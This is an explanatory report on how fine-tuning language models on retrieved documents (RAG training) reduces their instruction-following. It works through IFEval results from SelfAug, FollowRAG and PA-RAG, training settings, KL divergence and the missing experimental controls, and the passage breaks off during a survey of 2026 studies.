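# How training a language model to use retrieved documents can weaken its instruction-following

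## What are RAG training, instruction-following and distribution shift?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a language model with a search system to answer questions. The search system fetches documents that seem relevant to the question, software adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. Companies use RAG to answer questions from material the model never saw in training, such as internal manuals or recent news.

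Many developers also train the model to use retrieved documents. They fine-tune it, which means they continue its training, on examples that each contain a question, some retrieved documents and a target answer, so that it becomes more likely to produce those answers. This RAG training usually makes a model better at reading documents, but it can also make the model worse at tasks the training didn't cover. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *SelfAug* that a model's ability to follow instructions fell sharply after RAG training, while its factual knowledge barely changed.

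Instruction-following here means doing what a prompt asks, including meeting its constraints on the form of the answer. *Toward General Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dong, Song and colleagues, 2024) sorts such constraints into 22 types covering language, length, structure and keywords. A constraint can accompany a question with retrieved documents or appear in an ordinary prompt without them. The puzzle mostly concerns ordinary prompts, because they look nothing like the training data.

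The training example in the left column below is shortened from one in *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024). The prompt on the right imitates those in IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023).

| | RAG training example | IFEval-style test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Request | In which city does the Oberoi Group have its head office? | Why should someone visit Rome in winter? Answer in exactly three bullet points and do not use any commas. |
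| Documents | (1) The Oberoi Group runs its hotels from a head office in Delhi. (2) A Ritz-Carlton complex in central Jakarta has two towers, a hotel and an apartment block. (3) The Taj Mahal Palace hotel in Mumbai opened in 1903. | None |
| Correct response | Delhi | Any text with exactly three bullet points and no comma |

Only the first document helps with the Oberoi question. A search system might return the other two by mistake because they are also about hotels in Asian cities.

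### Why train a model to read documents?

Retrieval can help a language model without this training. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports large gains in how well a model predicted text when documents were placed before its input, without any change to the model. The argument for training is based on what happens when retrieval goes wrong.

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*. It answered correctly from memory, but got the answer wrong when they added a retrieved passage about an actor named Jason who had played a different character. Across five question-answering datasets, randomly chosen passages lowered accuracy every time, and even the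 top result from Google lowered it on two. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, and 1,000 examples were enough to teach it to ignore the irrelevant ones.

*Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning only on correct documents can make a model easier to distract. When half of the training examples contained distracting documents, the models did about as well on distracting documents as with no retrieval, and they still made good use of correct ones.

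A model should decline to answer when no document contains the answer, but models decline either too rarely or too often. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) finds them over-confident when all the documents are unhelpful, yet also liable to refuse questions whose answers they know. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) compares 16 models and finds that smaller models and those without instruction training tend to answer regardless, whereas larger instruction-trained ones refuse too much. Work summarised in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) finds that explicitly telling small models to abstain works well if the evidence is missing but fails if it is misleading. So developers still train models to abstain. *GRACE* (2026), for instance, rewards a model for answering when the evidence suffices and declining when it does not.

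RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning) is a widely cited method for building the training data. A chosen share of the training questions come with the relevant ("golden") document and irrelevant ones ("distractors"), normally four. The remaining questions come with only distractors but keep the correct answer as the target, which pushes the model to memorise the answer.

The second half of the recipe differs from training a model to abstain, though the two are easy to confuse. If we remove the first document from the Oberoi example, RAFT's target is still "Delhi", whereas the target in abstention training becomes a statement that the documents do not give the city. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason for RAFT's choice, which is that the model should be able to use what it has learned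 about the domain when the search fails. RAFT's real targets are also longer than the one in the table, with quotations from the relevant passages and reasoning based on them before the answer. "RAG training" therefore covers datasets that teach rather different habits, and a result from one may not carry over to another.

### What the training changes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the tokens in the target answer. If x is the prompt, documents included, and the target answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss that training tries to reduce is the negative log-probability of the answer:

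L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to one answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. A model that gave every answer token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

The sum normally runs over the answer only. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the objective this way in *LoRA*, where the model predicts a target given a prompt and only the target is scored. In the Oberoi example, the question and all three documents add no terms of their own to the loss, and the whole training signal comes from the word "Delhi". The loss also has no term for the Rome prompt, so any change in how the model handles bullet points during training is a side effect of adjusting weights that both tasks share.

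How many weights the training may adjust depends on the method. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. (Some papers' tables label this simply "SFT", although the cheaper methods usually minimise the same supervised loss.) The common cheaper method is LoRA, low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced. A model stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and adds a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices:

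W = W₀ + BA

Training updates only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so at the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

The rank, r, is the narrow dimension that B and A share. Suppose W₀ turns 4,096 input numbers into 4,096 output numbers, and r is 8. Then A reduces the 4,096 inputs to 8 numbers, and B expands those 8 into a correction to the outputs. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of trainable numbers as the rank times the combined number of inputs and outputs, here 8 × 8,192 = 65,536. The full matrix has about 16.8 million, so LoRA trains roughly 0.4% as many. A higher rank allows a wider range of corrections. Hu and colleagues note that if LoRA is applied to every weight matrix and the bias terms are also trained, raising the rank to that of the original matrices roughly recovers the flexibility of full fine-tuning.

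A low rank limits the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can move along them. A model trained with LoRA can therefore still end up behaving very differently from the original.

### Output distributions and how far they move

To say how differently, one has to compare what the two versions predict. For every position in a text, the model first computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

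pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the logit of token i. The resulting set of probabilities, which add up to 1, is the model's output distribution at that position.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the model is about to begin its answer to the Oberoi question. The original model tends to write full sentences, so "The" gets the highest logit. The logits are 1.95 for "The", 0.69 for "Delhi" and 0 for "Based" (as in "Based on the documents"), which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After some training on short answers, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss on the target "Delhi" has dropped from −ln 0.2, about 1.61, to −ln 0.5, about 0.69, so the training is working as measured by the loss.

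Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions lie. For each token, take the tuned model's probability and multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned and the original probability. Then add up the results:

KL(tuned, original) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ −0.224 + 0.458 + 0 = 0.234 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Individual terms can be negative, as the first one is here, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order of the distributions also matters. Huang and colleagues put the tuned model first, and reversing the order to KL(original, tuned) gives about 0.208 for these numbers.

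For a longer text, researchers average the divergence over many positions, so they have to choose which text to use. *RL's Razor* (2025) measures it on the new task. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) uses the training data, and Huang and colleagues penalise the divergence on the tokens of the training prompts. None of these directly measures the divergence on prompts like the one about Rome. A model could in principle diverge a lot on questions with documents and hardly at all on requests for bullet points, or the reverse, so anyone reporting a KL figure needs to name the text used.

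*Distribution gap* is the mismatch between the target answers and what the model would have written before training. *Distribution shift* is the change in the model's output distribution between the original and the fine-tuned version. In the Oberoi example, the original model's 0.2 for "Delhi" shows the gap, and the shift is 0.234 nats. A wide gap produces no shift unless the model is trained on the dataset. Once training starts, a wide gap leaves more to change, though the size of the shift also depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and which weights can be updated.

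In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) treat the gap as the underlying cause of problems in fine-tuning. They don't always distinguish a gap from a shift. In one figure caption, they use "distribution shift" to describe a response relative to the model, which this report calls a gap.

This weakening of instruction-following is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities when it learns something new. The idea is decades older than language models, and researchers apply it to both lost facts and lost skills. They detect forgetting by a lower score on a test of the earlier ability, but the score doesn't show whether the ability is gone from the weights or the model has just stopped using it. A model that now tends to give one-word answers might fail the Rome prompt in either case.

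### How IFEval scores an answer

Researchers nearly always test instruction-following with IFEval. Zhou and colleagues wrote its 541 prompts around 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, an answer entirely in lower case, an exact number of bullet points or a ban on commas. A prompt can combine several of these. The program needs no human or AI judge, so anyone can repeat the measurement. However, it checks only form, so if a prompt asks for three bullet points without commas, an answer in that format passes even if its content is nonsense.

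Suppose a model answers the Rome prompt with the line "Sure, here are three reasons:" followed by three bullet points without commas. The number of bullets is right, but the opening line contains a comma. The answer scores one out of two when instructions are counted separately, but the prompt as a whole fails because a prompt passes only if the answer meets every instruction in it.

Besides this strict verdict, Zhou and colleagues compute a loose one, because they found that the strict check sometimes rejects answers over trivial details. The program checks eight versions of the answer: the original, one without the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, one without the first line, one without the last line, and every combination of those edits. If any version satisfies an instruction, the instruction counts as followed. Dropping the first line removes the comma, so under loose scoring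 the Rome answer passes by instruction and by prompt. But loose scoring can wrongly pass an answer, such as one that exceeds a word limit until its first line is removed.

The four scores can differ widely. Zhou and colleagues' results for PaLM 2 S, a small Google model from 2023, ranged from 43.1% (strict, prompt-level) to 59.1% (loose, instruction-level). Papers also differ in which scores they report. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives only the strict prompt-level score in its main text, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four. For PaLM 2 S, that average would be 51.2%, eight points above the strict prompt-level score. Comparing absolute scores between papers is therefore often unsafe, though a model can be compared before and after training if both figures use the same score. Small differences also call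 for caution, because with 541 prompts, a prompt-level score near 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points from the choice of prompts alone.

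## How much instruction-following did the most direct experiment find lost?

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, passed 71.90% of IFEval's prompts before RAG training and 48.80% after it. Huang and colleagues measured this loss as a baseline for SelfAug, their proposed remedy, but their baselines are also the most direct evidence of the harm. They tested models before and after training on questions with retrieved documents, using two datasets, five sizes of Qwen model and one model from another family.

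Huang and colleagues published the paper in November 2025 in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The paper links to a public code repository, but no other team appears to have repeated the experiment.

### The training sets and settings

The smaller training set is the validation set of CRAG, the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark. Huang and colleagues tested on CRAG's public test set. Together, the two sets contain about 2,700 question-answer pairs with retrieved documents, but Huang and colleagues don't give the size of either set.

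OpenAI's GPT-4o grades each answer to a CRAG question. An accurate answer scores 1, a missing answer 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the CRAG score is the average, here multiplied by 100. A model with 40 right answers, 31 wrong ones and 29 refusals on 100 questions would score 9. A model that refused every question would score 0, which is higher than the original Qwen model's −13.11. Huang and colleagues attribute such low scores to the original models' tendency to make up answers when a question lacks the necessary context or has no answer. Learning when to decline could therefore account for much of the improvement after training.

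RAG-Instruct is a public set of 40,000 examples covering a variety of RAG situations. The settings for the two datasets were quite different:

| | CRAG | RAG-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Part of about 2,700 | 40,000 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 3 |
| Examples per update (batch size) | 16 | 512 |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
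| Number of updates (calculated) | Under 170 | About 235 |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Huang and colleagues used lower rates for full fine-tuning to keep the model from collapsing. With LoRA, the rate on CRAG was ten times the rate on RAG-Instruct. The RAG-Instruct model was trained on at least 44 times as many examples, counting repeats, but in large batches, so the number of updates differed far less.

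The experiment then tested the trained models on ten benchmarks. Four provide documents with their questions: CRAG's test set, ChatRAGBench (conversations about long documents), BioASQ (biomedicine) and OmniEval (finance). The other six, which have no documents, are IFEval, MATH (mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programs that must pass tests) and the multiple-choice tests MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC-C (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage).

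### What the 7-billion-parameter model lost

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The CRAG row uses the scale from −100 to 100, and the other rows are percentages.

| Benchmark | Original model | CRAG, LoRA | CRAG, full | RAG-Instruct, LoRA | RAG-Instruct, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.90 | 48.80 | 45.10 | 63.77 | 55.64 |
| MATH | 69.56 | 65.64 | 53.84 | 69.88 | 69.64 |
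| HumanEval | 79.88 | 78.05 | 76.83 | 76.83 | 46.34 |
| MMLU | 74.23 | 73.72 | 72.24 | 73.36 | 73.61 |
| ARC-C | 86.78 | 88.47 | 85.08 | 90.17 | 90.85 |
| HellaSwag | 85.48 | 84.55 | 83.72 | 83.45 | 82.21 |
| CRAG | −13.11 | 8.76 | 9.59 | −7.19 | −13.63 |
| ChatRAGBench | 24.04 | 31.90 | 25.92 | 34.82 | 34.92 |
| BioASQ | 66.76 | 59.70 | 59.41 | 66.47 | 68.82 |
| OmniEval | 66.05 | 51.64 | 42.58 | 66.62 | 66.37 |

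Huang and colleagues label the IFEval figure "accuracy", but it is almost certainly a prompt-level score, because every figure in that row matches a whole number of IFEval's 541 prompts. The scoring could have been strict or loose. The original model passed 389 prompts and the CRAG model trained with LoRA passed 264, a net loss of 125, or about a third of those the original passed. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the choice of prompts can't explain this 23-point drop, and can't easily explain the 8-point drop after LoRA training on RAG-Instruct.

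MMLU fell by at most 1.99 points in the same four models, and ARC-C rose in three of them. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that forgetting in language models is mostly a weakening of instruction-following rather than a loss of knowledge.

The contrast with knowledge is clear in their data, but instruction-following did not always fall the most. Full fine-tuning on CRAG also cut the MATH score by almost 16 points. Full fine-tuning on RAG-Instruct did not hurt the MATH score, but it cut HumanEval from 79.88% to 46.34%, or from 131 solved problems to 76. That is the largest fall in the table and twice the same model's loss on IFEval.

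The LoRA results fit the conclusion better. After LoRA training on either dataset, IFEval scores fell by far the most among the benchmarks without documents, and none of the others fell by as much as 4 points. But the CRAG model trained with LoRA also lost 14 points on OmniEval and 7 on BioASQ, which both test answering from documents. So training on CRAG made the model worse at some of the work that RAG training is meant to improve. Perhaps the model had learned to decline or to answer tersely, and such answers earn less credit on the other benchmarks. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues don't examine its answers.

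The contrast with knowledge may also reflect the format of the tests. All three knowledge tests are multiple-choice, whereas IFEval, MATH and HumanEval require written answers. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found a similar divide when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on science, tool use and law without retrieved documents. Most of the loss was on tests with written answers, including IFEval, code and mathematics, while scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and HellaSwag stayed fairly stable. They suggest testing the same capability in both formats to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that is hard to draw out of the model.

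Training can change a model's written answers in ways that wouldn't show up on a multiple-choice test. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors and found that its average IFEval answer shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, which could easily be too short to meet a required word count. But the same training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by 19.6 points and its IFEval score by only 9.4, so a multiple-choice format doesn't guarantee a stable score.

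### Other sizes and another model family

One might expect a larger model to have room for a new task without losing old skills. Huang and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on CRAG with LoRA, and their results don't bear this out:

| Parameters | IFEval before | IFEval after | Change | CRAG before | CRAG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.37 | 49.54 | −11.83 | −46.82 | 6.37 |
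| 7 billion | 71.90 | 48.80 | −23.10 | −13.11 | 8.76 |
| 14 billion | 79.67 | 45.84 | −33.83 | −26.29 | 14.31 |
| 32 billion | 77.45 | 60.81 | −16.64 | −40.90 | 17.98 |
| 72 billion | 83.73 | 52.87 | −30.86 | −20.30 | 19.92 |

The smallest model lost the least instruction-following ability and the 14-billion-parameter model lost the most, but the loss did not grow steadily with size. After training, the largest model followed instructions less well than the smallest one had before training. On CRAG itself, though, the trained models' scores rose with each increase in size.

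The models with 3 and 32 billion parameters improved the most on CRAG, by 53 and 59 points, and had the smallest losses on IFEval, so the loss doesn't seem to be simply a result of learning the task. However, one result per size is too little to establish a general rule, especially since the CRAG gain depends heavily on how badly the original model did.

Huang and colleagues list a single LoRA learning rate for CRAG. If they used it at every size, it may have suited some models better than others, and the results in the table would partly reflect that difference. Training settings can strongly affect forgetting. When Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, they again found that some settings caused severe forgetting, while others taught the new task about as well with little or none.

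Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, showed the opposite pattern from Qwen, losing more from RAG-Instruct than from CRAG. Its IFEval score fell from 75.87% to 70.98% after LoRA training on CRAG and to 64.33% after training on RAG-Instruct. (The starting figure is probably a small misprint, because no whole number of prompts out of 541 gives 75.87%.) Llama's loss from RAG-Instruct was more than twice its loss from CRAG, whereas Qwen lost nearly three times as much from CRAG as from RAG-Instruct.

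The drop of about 5 points on CRAG is also small enough that it could be due to chance. If the two scores came from independent samples of prompts, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.7 points. They come from the same prompts, so the true standard error is probably smaller, but calculating it would require the results for each prompt.

This reversal counts against the simplest explanation of Qwen's large loss, which is that the CRAG settings were harsh. The paper describes no separate settings for Llama, so Llama presumably went through CRAG training at the same high learning rate, yet it kept most of its instruction-following. The reversal also shows that neither dataset is more harmful for every model, so the harm must depend partly on the match between model and dataset. The distribution gap may be one reason, since Llama's own answers might already have been closer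 to CRAG's targets than Qwen's were, but Huang and colleagues don't report the gap for either model.

Llama may also have learned less from CRAG. Its score rose by about 8 points, from −8.24 to 0.00, while the Qwen model nearest in size gained 22. A score of zero can mean that right and wrong answers cancelled out, or that the model declined every question. Llama's ChatRAGBench score fell by 5 points, while Qwen's rose by 8. Huang and colleagues give no MMLU, MATH or HumanEval scores for Llama, so their evidence that knowledge survives RAG training comes only from Qwen.

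### Would gentler training have done less damage?

Huang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0005 would be very high for full fine-tuning, but LoRA usually needs higher rates. Prashant and colleagues, for example, tried LoRA rates from 0.0002 upwards and full fine-tuning rates of at most 0.0001. Huang and colleagues' rate is unremarkable by that standard, but their paper doesn't include a second rate for comparison. They mention a grid search (trying many combinations of settings) but don't say which scores they used to choose the final settings.

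The score used to choose training settings can matter a great deal. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, one combination of learning rate and batch size gave the best result on the new task. A gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower on that task but kept 9.27 points more on a set of older skills. Anyone who chose settings only by the new task would pick the more damaging combination and might then attribute the damage to fine-tuning in general. The same could have happened to Huang and colleagues if they chose their settings by the CRAG score.

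Gentle training settings don't always work so well, though. When Joshi and colleagues trained the model on bar examination questions, the best compromise they found still lowered scores on older skills by 9.9 points. In the experiment with invented authors, Prashant and colleagues removed the IFEval loss by using a small learning rate, but accuracy on the new facts then rose from 53.5% to only 65.8%, instead of 83.5%.

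A lower learning rate can even weaken instruction-following more. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that one pass of training cut Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 0.00005 and to 40.5% at 0.00001. After a second pass at the lower rate, the score was 41.6%. None of these comparisons used CRAG, so we can't infer from them what a gentler run of Huang and colleagues' experiment would have shown. But they are a reason not to assume that training Qwen on CRAG always lowers the score by 23 points.

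The same doubt affects the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues observe that full fine-tuning did more damage and infer that changing more parameters shifts the model further. But the LoRA rate was 50 times the full fine-tuning rate on CRAG and 10 times on RAG-Instruct, so the two methods differed in more than the number of trainable weights. (Their separate experiment on LoRA's rank belongs with the evidence on distribution shift.)

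In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), whether LoRA or full fine-tuning did better depended on which learning rates were tested. LoRA forgot less when each method used only the rate that was best for the new task. Across a range of rates, however, some version of full fine-tuning always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. Those experiments included GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, so the result may not carry over to Qwen. Still, testing each method at a single rate is not enough to rank them. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about variants of LoRA. It compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA and found that they worked best at different rates, but that their peak performance was within 1–2% once each had a suitable rate.

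On CRAG, the fully fine-tuned model passed 20 fewer IFEval prompts than the LoRA model, a gap of 3.7 points that could well be noise. The gap on RAG-Instruct is 8 points, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

### Repeated runs, a single benchmark and a missing control

Two training runs with identical settings can give different results because the order of the examples and some starting values are random. Huang and colleagues write that they ran five repeated experiments "to obtain the best value", and they report no average or spread. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that would be roughly 2.3 points.

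How this biases the IFEval figures depends on what "best" means. If Huang and colleagues took the best IFEval score, the typical loss was larger than the one they report. If they took the run with the best CRAG score, its IFEval result could be better or worse than usual. If they took the best value for each benchmark separately, one column of results could combine several models. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with SelfAug scores 10.94 on CRAG in one table and 11.24 in another, a small sign that the tables don't all come from the same runs. Variation of that size would barely change a 23-point loss, but it matters more for Llama's 5-point loss.

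Huang and colleagues measured instruction-following only with IFEval. They don't break the score down by type of instruction, so a reader can't tell whether the trained model wrote too little, ignored formatting or left out required words. Those failures would need different fixes. They also didn't test whether a model follows a request for, say, two sentences in French when the prompt contains five web pages, which may matter more to someone who deploys a RAG system.

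Most importantly, the experiment lacks a comparison that would isolate the effect of the documents. Huang and colleagues compare each trained model with the original, which had no further training. The difference therefore includes every effect of fine-tuning on CRAG, including those of its answer style and the learning rate, and some of it might have appeared without retrieval. Fine-tuning without retrieved documents can cause large losses. When Prashant and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B on instructions and answers in Galician, a language with little coverage in the model's original training, IFEval fell by 45.6 points and MMLU by only 2.1. Qwen's training on CRAG produced much the same pattern.

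Huang and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics and on code, and they report only some decline in instruction-following. The model was already good at both, and most of its gains were under one percentage point. Those datasets also differ from CRAG in their questions and answers, so the milder decline doesn't show that the documents caused the larger loss with CRAG. In another experiment, the loss grew when they added documents, but that doesn't show it either, because every version included retrieved text.

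A closer control would train the same model on CRAG's questions and answers with the documents deleted, at the same learning rate and for the same number of updates. But deleting the documents would also change what the examples teach, because the model would have to recall each answer or guess, as in RAFT's distractor-only examples. Comparing documents of the same length but different usefulness would help separate the effect of reading a long prompt from the effect of learning to answer without evidence.

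## Do other studies find the same loss?

Two other teams trained models on questions with documents and found that IFEval scores rose. Neither result refutes Huang and colleagues, because one team started from models without any instruction training and the other used training questions that included format requirements. Some other studies of training with documents do find losses, but on different tests, which measure either how well models follow constraints in prompts that contain documents or general knowledge and reasoning.

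### Constraints in prompts that contain documents

Dong and colleagues built a benchmark, FollowRAG, to test prompts that contain both retrieved documents and a constraint, which Huang and colleagues had not tested. Its roughly 2,800 questions come from four public question-answering datasets. For each question, Dong and colleagues drew one to four constraints from their 22 types and checked that they didn't conflict. A language model then combined the question and constraints into a natural-sounding request. The full prompt contained this request and the passages that a search system found for the question.

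Each reply gets two scores. The constraint score is the share of constraints the reply meets, which a program checks, as in IFEval. GPT-4o separately judges whether the reply answers the question and gives it 1, 0.5 or 0. Suppose a model is given the Oberoi question with its three documents and asked to answer in at least 30 words, all in lower case. If it replies "Delhi", it gets full marks for the answer and zero out of two for the constraints.

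Dong and colleagues used the benchmark mainly to test their own training data, but they also trained four ordinary models for comparison. The training set held 60,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats between users and ChatGPT, and 40,000 question-answering examples with retrieved passages. The models made three passes over it at a learning rate of 0.000007. These are the scores before and after:

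| Model | Constraints met, with documents | Answer score, with documents | IFEval (strict, prompt-level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.8 → 19.3 | 29.0 → 58.3 | 14.6 → 23.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 28.2 → 14.7 | 36.5 → 54.9 | 25.1 → 36.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 32.0 → 19.8 | 41.9 → 56.1 | 35.5 → 38.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.2 → 15.0 | 13.0 → 64.6 | 24.6 → 32.5 |

(The 32.0 is probably a misprint for about 32.9, because the same model's scores on the four question sets run from 32.4 to 33.7.)

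Three of the four models got much better at answering from documents but worse at meeting constraints in those answers. The drops are too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. FollowRAG contains roughly 6,200 constraints, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, or somewhat more because constraints in the same prompt may be met or missed together.

It is harder to say what the models lost, because all four started as base models, which have learned only to continue text. Given the Oberoi prompt, a base model might answer the question, then invent another one and answer that too. Such a reply would easily exceed 30 words and might contain a required keyword by accident. Training replaces these rambling replies with short, mostly correct answers that no longer meet the requirements by accident. The score can therefore fall even if the model never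 followed instructions.

The figures fit this account, though they don't prove it. After training, all four models met between 14.7% and 19.8% of the constraints, regardless of their starting scores. Llama3-8B improved because it began at 5.2%, with few accidental passes to lose. Its base version also solved just one of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, so something about its output may have prevented accurate scoring. Huang and colleagues started with models that already had instruction training, so this account can't explain the losses they found.

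The results on prompts without documents are nearly the opposite of theirs. IFEval scores rose for every model. MMLU scores fell from 44.5% to 32.1% for Mistral-7B and by just under 3 points for the two Qwen models, but rose by 6 points for Llama3-8B. The ShareGPT conversations probably account for the rise on IFEval, since they, like IFEval, consist of ordinary requests without documents. But no model in the comparison was trained only on the conversations or only on the question-answering examples, so the effect of each part is unknown.

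Dong and colleagues interpret the fall as a failure of general instruction training to carry over to prompts with documents, but their own baselines complicate this explanation. They also trained Mistral-7B on two public instruction datasets, Conifer and Evol-Instruct, each combined with the same amount of question-answering data. These models met 29.5% and 38.4% of the FollowRAG constraints, compared with 25.8% for the base model. Training on questions with documents therefore doesn't have to lower the score below the base model's, and the other data in the mixture makes a large difference. The Evol-Instruct model was less accurate than the ShareGPT model, however, with an answer score of 48.5 against 58.3.

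The documents themselves also make constraints harder to follow. Dong and colleagues varied the number of passages in the test prompts and found that adding a single passage lowered the trained models' constraint scores by more than 6% (presumably percentage points). With ten passages, the drop for Qwen1.5-14B exceeded 10%. Because the drop comes from adding passages to the prompt, it could also occur in a model without any RAG training. Finding out whether training makes it larger would require the same measurements on untrained models, but the analysis covers only trained ones.

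### The same questions with and without documents

Huang and colleagues' experiment didn't include a model trained on the same questions without the documents. Bhushan and colleagues trained such a model while developing PA-RAG, a method for teaching a model the contents of a specialised collection of documents, but they didn't test how well it followed instructions.

Bhushan and colleagues chose two technical manuals that IBM published in 2024, after the training data for their main model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had been collected. A larger model wrote questions and answers about the manuals, 4,122 for training on the first and 27,056 for training on the second. The researchers then used LoRA to train one version of Mistral with RAFT, giving it only distractors for 60% of the questions. They trained another version on the same questions and target answers without any passages.

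To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They repeated the comparison on two Llama models, and all three models had instruction training beforehand. The last four columns give the change from the original average:

| Model | Original average | Manual 1, with documents | Manual 1, without | Manual 2, with documents | Manual 2, without |
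|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.4 | −5.4 | −5.7 | −4.8 | −5.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.9 | −1.9 | −3.1 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 45.4 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |

Training with documents caused a smaller loss than training without them in five of the six comparisons, and an equal loss in the sixth. One possible reason is that a model can sometimes copy an answer from a passage instead of memorising it, which would require smaller changes to its weights. But the differences are small, and Bhushan and colleagues kept whichever checkpoint (saved copy of the model) did best on held-out questions, so the two versions may have trained for different lengths of time. In a variant of RAFT that showed questions both with and without their relevant passages, Mistral lost 6.4 and 5.6 points, about as much as it lost without documents.

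The losses behind the average were uneven. For the Mistral model trained on the first manual without documents, MMLU fell from 59.0% to 57.6%, while one of the GSM8K scores fell from 41.9% to 35.7%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions with a single correct option fell from 52.4% to 39.0%, so the damage wasn't limited to written answers. Fine-tuning on plain questions and answers can therefore leave broad knowledge nearly intact and still do considerable damage elsewhere, the same pattern Huang and colleagues found after training with documents.

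These results make it less likely that retrieved text causes models to forget. They don't show whether it weakens instruction-following, because none of the four benchmarks tests that. A model could lose the same amount of mathematical ability whether or not it is trained with documents, but lose more of its ability to follow format requests in one case than in the other.

In a smaller experiment, Bhushan and colleagues trained Mistral with RAFT on material from 50 Wikipedia-based documents, which the model had probably seen before, and tested it on 50 questions. Its general average fell by 8.4 points. The share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's reply fell from 46.7% to 35.7%, but a Llama judge marked 78% of replies correct both before and after training. A second judge, Mixtral, marked 78% correct before and 74% after, a difference of two questions. Training had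 probably made the answers shorter or differently worded more often than it had made them wrong. Bhushan and colleagues suggest that training on a single answer to each question leads the model to overfit to that answer's form.

### Losses and gains in 2026

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained models on a much narrower task. The model reads a large set of documents and a query, and outputs only the four-digit code of the document that answers it. After this training, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 40.2% to 33.6% on MMLU and from 47.3% to 38.3% on HellaSwag, compared with the same model as released. Guessing would score 25% on either test, so the model lost roughly two-fifths of its margin over guessing. A second small model, SmolLM2-360M, lost 9.0 points on HellaSwag. (Its MMLU score was at the level of guessing from the start.)

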